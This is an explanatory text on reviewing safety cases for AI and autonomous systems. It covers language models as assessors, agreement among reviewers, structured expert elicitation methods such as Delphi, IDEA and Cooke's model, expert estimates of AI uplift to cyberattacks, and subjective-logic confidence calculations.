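People who review whole safety cases may well agree less. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to find the argument in this material, and may check its presentation instead of its content. Two reviewers who read different parts have not really judged the same evidence, so a trial should record what each of them read.

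### Language models as extra raters

Language models can read 500 pages quickly, so developers may want to use them as assessors. Yu and colleagues turned published criteria for reviewing safety cases into formal rules and had four models apply them. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real defects but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still needed. Stronger models have appeared since, and a team should test the one it plans to use.

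*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings with those of people. ARGOS is a method for generating descriptions of hazards involving household robots, such as a robot that brakes to avoid a child and spills hot soup. Three human reviewers and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 108 descriptions, produced by ARGOS and two simpler prompting methods, on three criteria from 1 to 10. The human reviewers did not know which method had produced which description.

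Chen and colleagues report that the model scored about 1.5 points too high. Subtracting 1.5 would not correct it, however, because the gap varies. The following table gives the model's average score minus the human average, calculated from their results:

| Criterion | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | +1.91 | +1.50 | +1.52 |
| Finding rare hazards | −0.19 | +1.37 | +1.30 |
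| Use for deriving safety requirements | +0.72 | +1.99 | +1.57 |

The model and the humans both rated ARGOS the best method. But they ranked the two simpler methods in opposite order on all three criteria, although the model's scores for physical realism were almost equal. The human reviewers disliked the step-by-step descriptions because, though orderly, they were repetitive. One, about a robot delivering hot water, mentioned the risk of slipping six times. The model gave these descriptions an average of 7.45 for usefulness in deriving requirements, and the humans gave them 5.46. With a pass mark of 6, the descriptions would pass on the model's average but fail on the humans'.

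The human average is also an imperfect benchmark. Chen and colleagues mention an analysis of agreement among the three reviewers, but the results they discuss are averages and include no agreement coefficient. If the reviewers often disagreed, part of the gap between the model and the humans could be ordinary disagreement between raters.

Clegg and colleagues examined language models as judges of text in safety-critical work. They cite studies in which these judges were unreliable on questions that need specialist knowledge. In nuclear medicine, for example, a model-based score matched radiologists' assessments only modestly. Judgements can also change when someone rewords the prompt, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Clegg and colleagues find that the more successful uses mostly involve sorting cases into categories. Such tasks do not require the judge to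 notice that something is missing, which a safety reviewer often has to do.

A team can test a model as it would a new human assessor, by running it on the trial items and comparing its agreement with each human to the humans' agreement with one another. The team also repeats the run with reworded prompts. If the model performs well, the team can use it to flag items for a second look, but its verdict should not replace a human vote. Five runs of one model do not amount to five assessors, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, a rule that calls in a human only when automated judges disagree will miss the errors the judges share.

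### Agreement and correctness

Disagreement between assessors sets a minimum for their average error rate. In the example with 50 items, the two assessors disagree on 12. If each item has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong on each of the 12, so at least 12 of their 100 judgements (12%) are wrong. Their agreement on the other 38 items doesn't set a maximum, because both could be wrong on any of them.

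In the hospital study, the two groups agreed completely about omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, because both had overlooked them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the groups' lists with incidents involving the same antibiotics that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither group had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses.

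The groups' scores for severity and probability also had no statistically significant correlation with the scores in the incident reports. This is weaker evidence, because there were few incidents, hospital staff do not report everything, and the scores in the reports were themselves human judgements. The groups also rated what might happen, while the staff rated incidents that had already happened.

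A panel's shared view can also conflict with a written rule. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-stage data analysis, three experts independently reviewed 30 decision points. At six of them, the benchmark's scorer had marked the agent wrong, but at least two experts found its conduct acceptable, and at five of the six all three did. Either the scorer was too strict or the experts shared a mistaken standard. *DMAIC-Bench* acknowledges that agreement alone cannot settle whether the experts applied the correct rule.

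To test whether experts are correct, a team needs cases where it knows the right answer independently of their judgement, such as designs that later failed in testing. Such cases are scarce for AI systems, and none exist for failures that nobody has yet seen. Where they are available, the team should report both the agreement statistic and the number of bad designs each assessor passed.

### Keeping disagreement on the record

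Teams often discuss their differences and record only a final score. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each possible failure separately, and the team then discussed the discrepancies until it agreed. The team kept no formal record of the original differences, so a reader cannot tell which final scores the physicists agreed on from the start and which took long discussion.

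Assessors have good reasons to discuss their ratings. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that team members gave considerably different scores and that different ways of combining the scores changed which failures took priority. They suggest that agreeing on scores through discussion may be better than using a mathematical procedure, because people then explain and resolve their differences. Discussion may reveal, for example, that one assessor overlooked a test result. A team can have these benefits and still keep the original ratings.

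The original ratings show an assessor where a requirement is unclear. In one *DMAIC-Bench* case, an index of measurement quality was 4.82 and the rule required 5. Two experts thought the shortfall too small to rule out a limited analysis, while the third left the question undecided. They differed on how strictly to apply the threshold. Whoever wrote the rule could settle this for future cases by stating whether any shortfall is acceptable, but only if they learn of the disagreement.

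An average score can hide serious disagreement. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 have the same mean as 9, 9 and 3, and the 3 may come from the only reviewer with the relevant expertise.

A visible record has two drawbacks. Experts may soften their views if a developer or a court could later read them, and a developer may fear that any dissent will delay approval. The team can reduce the first problem by listing each expert's field instead of their name in the published safety case and making the names available to the independent assessor. The second is harder to avoid, because dissent that points to a real danger ought to delay approval.

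## Collecting and combining expert judgements

A safety case sometimes needs a number that nobody can measure. Suppose the train team needs the probability that its system misses a fallen tree in heavy snow, but has no images of fallen trees in snow. It can ask experts to estimate the probability, but their answers will depend partly on how the team asks. Structured expert judgement is a fixed, documented procedure for collecting several people's judgements and combining them. It aims to stop experts from interpreting the question differently, deferring to the most senior person or overstating their confidence, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack.

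The usual precedent is NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters for it over several years. A team assessing an AI system can likewise ask experts to estimate individual parameters instead of giving one verdict on the whole system, though rarely with so many people.

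### From the question to the record

Most procedures contain some version of the following steps.

| Step | What happens | Bias or error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | The team defines a quantity that someone could in principle check | Experts answer different questions |
| Select experts | The team recruits people with different backgrounds and employers | Shared blind spots |
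| Practise | Experts answer questions with known answers and see their results | Overconfidence |
| Collect private estimates | Each expert writes down a number, a range and reasons | Anchoring on someone else's number |
| Share reasons | Experts see or discuss one another's arguments | Attention only to evidence for one's first view |
| Collect revised estimates | Each expert answers again in private | Pressure to conform |
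| Combine | An analyst applies a rule chosen beforehand | Choice of the rule that gives a convenient result |
| Publish | The team releases every estimate and reason | Selective reporting |

Framing the question takes the most care. The team could ask experts, "In how many of 1,000 approaches to a fallen tree, by day and in heavy snow, would the system fail to report the tree in time for the train to stop?" This is better than asking "How reliable is the system in snow?", which has no checkable answer. The team would also have to define heavy snow and the size of the tree.

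Lorenz and Fritz found how easily unclear wording can mislead respondents when they had language models repeat a human study of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The briefing gave a 30% probability that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each of two panels started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After the researchers clarified the question, one panel's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

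A team also has to decide how finely to divide a question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) splits a cyberattack into steps and asks experts about each. Small questions are easier to answer and to link to test results. However, experts may imagine different ways of carrying out each step, and their combined answers may then describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

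### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer questions privately and give their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasoning behind unusual answers. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers converge. Anonymity makes it hard for a well-known expert to dominate. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

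IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers with a moderator and revise them once in private. The discussion should clear up ambiguous words and bring out evidence, but the experts do not have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to choose emerging issues in biology, kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

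In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Experts should be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they have to give a 90% range. An analyst then has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 missed trees in 1,000, with 60% confidence in a range of 10 to 30. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 5 to 35. This assumes that the width of the range is proportional to the confidence level, which may be wrong.

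In Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. Experts who do well on the test questions get more weight on the real ones.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private, with reasons | Private: best guess, range and confidence | Private: usually three quantiles |
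| Exchange | Anonymous written summary | Moderated discussion | Not needed for the scoring |
| Revision | Repeated, usually until answers converge | Once | Not needed for the scoring |
| Combination | Mean or median of the last round | Usually a simple average | Average weighted by test performance |
| Test questions | Not needed | Useful for practice | Essential |

There is some evidence that discussion improves expert judgements. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* adds that groups using IDEA accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Its writers helped to develop IDEA, so they aren't neutral, but replication is a good test because researchers can eventually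 check the predictions against the results.

The rule for combining answers can matter as much as the discussion. Suppose one expert thinks the system would miss between 1% and 3% of the trees, and another thinks between 11% and 13%. IDEA recommends averaging the ends of the ranges, which here gives 6% to 8%, a range that neither expert finds plausible. An analyst can instead turn each expert's answer into a probability distribution and mix the distributions, which keeps one cluster near 2% and another near 12%. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* reports mixed evidence on whether averaging performs as well as mixing. For a safety case, mixing has the advantage of showing readers the disagreement.

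### Cooke's calibration score

Calibration is the match between the confidence an expert states and how often that expert is right. In the usual format of Cooke's model, the expert gives three quantiles for each question, which are the values that the expert believes the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values over many questions should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

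Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. For N test questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ sₖ · ln(sₖ / pₖ), summed over the four intervals,

where sₖ is the share of true values that fell into interval k and pₖ is the share expected. T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as T. In other words, it is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

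Consider two experts who each answer ten test questions. Expert A's true values fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

and the score is about 0.83. No other result on ten questions scores higher, because half a true value cannot fall into an interval. Expert B's true values fall 4, 1, 1 and 4 times, so

T = 20 × [2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45)] ≈ 27.3,

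and the score is about 0.000005, or 5 in a million. B expected about one true value in ten to fall outside the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, but eight did. The chi-squared calculation is only approximate for so few questions, but an exact one would not rescue B. A calibrated expert would have eight or more of ten true values outside that range about four times in ten million.

The score falls steeply between these two cases:

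| True values in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

### Information and weight

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges that are of little use. Cooke's model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's information on that question is

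Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the extended interval that the expert's interval k takes up. The information score is the average over all the test questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly.

Suppose the extended interval runs from 0 to 100. A gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80, so the four intervals take up 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 of it, and A's information score is 0.23. B gives 40, 50 and 60, and B's information score is 1.15, five times as high. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores. If each expert's information is the same on every question, A's product is 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19 and B's is about 0.000006, so B gets about 0.003% of the total weight.

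Information matters more when the calibration scores are closer. An expert with the 2, 3, 3, 2 result from the table and B's narrow ranges would have a product of about 0.12 and get 38% of the weight in a panel with A.

The analyst multiplies each expert's distribution for the real question by that expert's weight and adds the results. The analyst can also give zero weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the combined distribution on the test questions as if it came from another expert, and picks the cut-off that gives the best score.

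### Performance weights or equal weights

The alternative is to give each of n experts a weight of 1/n. In the example, half the combined distribution would then come from B, whose ranges were wrong eight times out of ten. A certifier who knew of that record would find it hard to justify giving B as much influence as A.

The main question is whether experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical institute scored significantly better than its students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. The scores can therefore be used to detect a large difference in expertise, but differences within a panel of specialists should be smaller and harder to detect.

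Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights and with the best expert alone. But they judged the results on the same test questions, and by the same product of scores, that they had used to set the weights. As the 2022 paper points out, this may have favoured Cooke's method, and does not show how well the weights work on new questions. A fairer comparison would use some of the test questions to set the weights and the others to score the combined distributions.

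Luck also affects the weights. With many independent questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, they deserve equal weight, but one will get at least twice the other's weight half the time, and at least ten times the other's weight one time in ten.

More test questions help to separate good experts from bad ones, but only if the questions are sufficiently independent. If all the questions come from one unusually wet winter, for example, every expert may get many answers wrong for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts, but it rejected up to 68% when the questions were dependent. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions used in three social science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent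 ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

This doesn't always change the result. Calleo recalculated 45 published studies with assumed levels of dependence that reduced the effective number of questions by a fifth to a half. More than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. The choice of weights may also make little difference to the final estimate. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a study by Bamber and colleagues in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. The median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about the same with performance weights as with equal weights.

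Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might expect a better score from reporting something other than their real belief. If one member of a panel of five gets nearly all the weight, the other four can do little to correct for that person's blind spots.

Weighting experts equally is probably the better default for AI, where good test questions are scarce. A team that has some can still use them to identify overconfident experts, who need more practice or should leave the panel before anyone sees the answers to the real question. The team can also calculate the result with equal weights and with weights based on the test questions, and should tell the certifier if only one result meets the requirement.

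### Finding test questions for AI

A useful test question requires the same kind of knowledge as the real question, and its answer is known to the analyst but not to the experts. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts estimated future price changes, and the facilitator based the test questions on past price changes.

The train team could do something similar for familiar conditions. It could ask experts what an earlier detector scored in fog, or how often it missed a dummy at 200 metres, provided the results are unpublished. These questions are fairly similar to one about a new detector in fog, but less similar to one about trees in snow. The answers may reveal almost nothing about an expert's ability to judge a kind of obstacle that no detector has met. For new hazards, the team has no record of past cases to draw questions from.

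Benchmarks can supply many questions. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of language models to estimate it from the other agents' results. They repeated this across three benchmarks. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But across the models tested, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

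Human panels could take the same kind of test, which would show whether they can predict benchmark results. Predicting harm is harder, and even after an incident, an analyst often cannot tell which expert was right. If one expert put the probability at 1% and another at 10%, a single accident is consistent with both estimates, so the analyst would need many comparable cases to judge between them.

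### Panels on AI and cyberattacks

Several studies have used expert panels to turn benchmark results into estimates of risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts estimated how much a language model would help a criminal group trying to create malware for an attack on a large company. The group's assumed chance of success without a model was 25%. The experts looked at five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

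The researchers invited 20 people. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misinterpreted the question. The experts followed the IDEA protocol in two separate groups, with 15 minutes for each task. Their final answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The mean is 58%, about 12 percentage points from the nearest answer.

Members of the higher group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. The lower group thought that hacking challenges are tidy, isolated problems, unlike creating real malware. The groups disagreed about construct validity, meaning what the benchmark measures, and neither was missing a fact that the other could supply.

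Discussion made the difference between the two groups harder to see from within either one. On the fourth task, it narrowed the range of answers from 20 percentage points to 5 in the higher group and from 3 points to zero in the lower group. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the researchers had run only one group, they could easily have mistaken its agreement for evidence that its answer was right. With only five people, this pattern may be chance, but it is a good reason to run two panels separately when the budget allows.

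Some of the wording in the pilot was also vague. Experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, and whether the model could solve a task consistently or only once. In the later methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues specified that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten. They also gave the experts practice in calibration and had experienced forecasters question them about their reasons.

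The same research group then ran a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine experts estimated factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each of the two rounds required as many as 50 estimates from each expert. The process took weeks or months, which may partly explain why so few accepted.

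The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. One reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a cost has no upper limit. For quantities, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and may have overlooked it.

The researchers could not calculate calibration scores because they had no known answers to compare against. Instead, they checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. This correlation varied between 0.08 and 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts acknowledged their unusual position much more than others. However, an expert who is far from the average may be the only one who is right. The researchers combined the answers with equal weight for each expert, and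 they recommend against using the exact figures for decisions.

Panels of language models are much cheaper than panels of human experts, but their agreement can be misleading. Lorenz and Fritz gave copies of one model different professional roles. In the ransomware study, the copies' answers differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after they exchanged reasons. When different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The roles therefore added little independence. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's answers were on average 5.0 points from those of the human group that gave higher answers, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, but this doesn't show that the higher group was right.

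### Approvals and estimates

A panel that has to approve or reject a design can use much of this. If its members vote privately, give written reasons, discuss them and vote privately again, they are essentially using IDEA with "met" and "not met" in place of numbers. The panel can also keep the rule for combining the votes and the published record. Delphi's repeated rounds are less suitable if they continue until the reviewers agree, because a reviewer who sees a real danger should not have to give way for the process to end.

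Averages are also risky for approvals because they can hide a single well-founded objection, and weighting experts by their performance on test questions could make this worse. If the only railway engineer on the panel did badly on questions about image processing, the engineer's warning might get almost no weight.

Cooke's scores are calculated from numerical answers, so they do not apply directly to votes. The nearest equivalent is to count each reviewer's wrong verdicts in a trial with planted faults, as described earlier. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tried something similar with numbers, falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

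A numerical estimate can also settle a pass-or-fail requirement if the requirement specifies which point of the combined distribution has to meet the threshold. Suppose the experts' combined distribution for the probability of missing a tree has a median of 0.8% and a 95% quantile of 3%. If the project's objective is 1%, the system passes on the median but fails on the 95% quantile. The team has to choose which of the two to use before it collects the estimates.

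## Stating confidence and doubt in the safety case

When a panel approves a design, the approval becomes evidence for a claim in the safety case, and someone must state how strongly it supports that claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish the measured claim from the useful claim. The measured claim describes the evidence itself, for example that four reviewers voted "met" on every criterion. The useful claim is what the developer wants to conclude from that evidence, for example that the track detector finds the track at every distance up to the stopping distance. The safety case must justify the step from the first to the second with reasons such as the reviewers' competence and the test results they saw.

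Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish how safe a system is from how confident an assessor can be in a claim about its safety. The train project's objective, that the system miss at most 1% of obstacles, concerns safety. An assessor who is 95% confident that the train meets the objective expects to be wrong in one such assessment out of twenty. The same evidence would justify more confidence in a weaker objective, such as missing at most 2% of obstacles.

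### Subjective logic

Subjective logic is a method of calculating with uncertain claims, set out by Audun Jøsang. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use it to attach an opinion to each claim in a safety case. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it,

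b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and its usual value for a claim that is either true or false is 2. The opinion also includes a base rate a, the probability the analyst would give the claim without any evidence. To obtain a single figure, the projected probability, the analyst adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

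P = b + a · u.

With eight supporting observations, none against and a base rate of 0.5, belief is 8/10 = 0.8, uncertainty is 0.2, and the projected probability is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The following table compares this with two other cases:

| For | Against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
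| 80 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The last two rows have the same projected probability, so reporting only that number would hide the fact that they call for different responses. In the second row, more evidence could still change the result considerably. In the third, the evidence is plentiful, and an assessor should ask about the eight observations against the claim.

A safety case usually needs several claims to hold at once, so confidence in the whole argument can be quite low even when confidence in each claim looks high. For example, if three independent claims each have a projected probability of 0.9, the probability that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

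### What counts as an observation

The formulas work for any count, so the result depends on what the analyst decides to count. Suppose the eight supporting observations are eight experts' approvals of the track detector's design. Treating them as eight independent observations is itself a judgement, because the experts may share blind spots. The analyst might decide that they are worth fewer:

| Approvals count as | Uncertainty | Projected probability | Three such claims |
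|---|---|---|---|
| 8 observations | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 observations | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2 observations | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 observation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The base rate is also a choice. A value of 0.5 gives a claim even odds before anyone has examined it, which is generous for a claim that a new system is safe. With a base rate of 0.1, eight independent approvals give 0.82 instead of 0.90.

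With these settings the projected probability equals (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for estimating the probability that the next observation will be favourable. After eight approvals, 0.9 is therefore an estimate of the probability that a ninth reviewer would approve. It is not the probability that the design is sound, which depends on how often reviewers approve bad designs.

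Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, and a design is as likely to be good as bad. One approval then raises the probability that the design is good to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. Eight independent approvals would raise the odds to about 168,000 to 1. If seven of the reviewers copied the first, the probability would stay at 82%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds:

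P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁),

where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the pieces of evidence. The ratio is high when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but is expected if the claim is true. In the example, an independent second approval has a ratio of 0.90/0.77, which raises the probability from 82% to 95%. For a reviewer who always copies the first, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the second approval adds nothing.

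### Updating confidence with data

Confidence in a claim should also change once the system is in use. Herd and Heinemann attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each is a measurement with a threshold, and a result on the wrong side of it counts against the claim. The idea comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

Herd and Heinemann tested their method on a detector of traffic cones at simulated motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then added uncertainty by hand because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data. The correction was sensible, but its size was a matter of judgement.

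In the simulation, a monitor examined ten video frames at a time and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance. The method slowly raised belief in the claim when there were no violations and immediately moved part of that belief to disbelief when there were any. In one scenario, the detector missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, and belief fell sharply before slowly recovering. Both belief and uncertainty were lower at the end of that scenario than at the start. A short night-time scenario left more uncertainty because it produced little data.

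The immediate penalty departs from ordinary probability theory and is intended to make the figure react quickly to danger. The updated figure is therefore better understood as a warning signal than as the probability that the claim is true. The monitor also had the exact position of every simulated cone, but a train in service has no such reference data. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of frames are independent, and acknowledge that future work should drop this assumption. Ten nearly identical frames, like eight like-minded reviewers, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

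*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies subjective logic to a different problem, which is that an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to being in one situation and 20% to being in another, each new observation counts as 0.8 of an observation for the first and 0.2 for the second. The method then weights the situations by how often they occur to produce an overall estimate.

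They tested it on an object detector with labelled images from a large driving dataset. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

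An assessor who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to suspect that the detector missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk. The estimate for those conditions is rough because it is based on only 22 people, and the same model gives a 95% interval for recall of about 10% to 44%. But even the upper end is well below the daytime figure, so the data justify restricting use in such fog until the developers have improved or retested the detector.

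The choice of base rate matters little where data are plentiful. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for clear days by 0.0004 and the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283. In an extreme case, the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimated recall at 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which an assessor should read as almost no information.

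Herd and colleagues list several weaknesses. The method treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant, half-hidden one. It gives old data as much weight as new data, although performance may change, and it cannot cover situations that nobody listed. The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with little or no data.

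### Criticism of calculated confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined whether such calculations are reliable enough for deciding whether a critical system should enter service. They reviewed 12 published techniques, reproducing each technique's own example where they could and then varying it to look for an implausible result. They kept the original structure and weights as far as possible so that nobody could blame the result on misuse.

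They found counterexamples for nine techniques, including one by Duan and colleagues that used belief, disbelief and uncertainty much as subjective logic does. The other three did not pass the test either, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had one that was unsuitable for variation.

One common fault was that a technique could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, with complete confidence in the controls for 20 and no evidence for the last. Averaging the confidence would give 20/21, or about 95%, even though the last hazard might be uncontrolled. Another fault was that the score could depend on how the team divided the hazards. If the team lists "obstacle on the track" as one hazard with a confidence of 0.95, that part of the argument scores 0.95. If it lists people, trees and vehicles separately at 0.95 each and multiplies,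 the score falls to 0.86, though nothing about the train has changed.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. Most of the publications offered only an example with a plausible answer. One technique had an experiment with 31 master's students, whose own assessments differed from the calculated ones by roughly one step on a five-point scale. The experimenters used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and, apparently, to test it. For another technique, a survey recorded safety experts' opinions but did not measure accuracy. Of the 21 experts, 13 agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments, and the rest were neutral.

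The newer work on subjective logic answers this criticism only in part. Herd and Heinemann rely on illustrative scenarios, the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway considered inadequate. By contrast, Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and their estimates converged on those rates. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold and each observation is clearly a success or a failure. It is much weaker evidence for applying the same formulas to expert approvals.

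Barrett and colleagues report a different reply from Bloomfield and Rushby. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, an assessor calculates confidence only after judging the argument to be logically sound, and the calculation is conservative. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the approach, explains that the doubt about the top claim is normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence. Three claims with a doubt of 0.1 each leave a total doubt of 0.3, or a confidence of 0.7, slightly below the 0.73 from multiplication. The sum is a safe upper limit on the doubt even if the claims depend on one another. It also solves the averaging problem, since one wholly unsupported claim reduces the confidence to zero. But the total still rises if a team splits one hazard into three and assigns each the original doubt.

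The two sides are closer than they seem. The slides recommend using the calculated doubt to find weak parts of an argument and compare alternatives, but rule out using it for overall decisions. Graydon and Holloway objected mainly to using such figures to decide whether a system should enter service. Practitioners seem to share their scepticism. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

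### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0 relies mainly on a qualitative method. A defeater is a reason why part of an argument may fail. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. For the claim that the track detector works up to the stopping distance, the record might look like this:

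| Doubt | Kind | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| In one test the detector lost the track at 450 metres | Rebutting | The developers enlarged the images and repeated the test successfully |
| The reviewers saw only average scores | Undermining | The reviewers voted again after seeing scores for each distance |
| The developers retrained the detector after the approval | Undercutting | The reviewers examined the new version and its test results |
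| The tests included very little snow | Undermining | Unresolved; the operator accepts the remaining risk and restricts use in snow |

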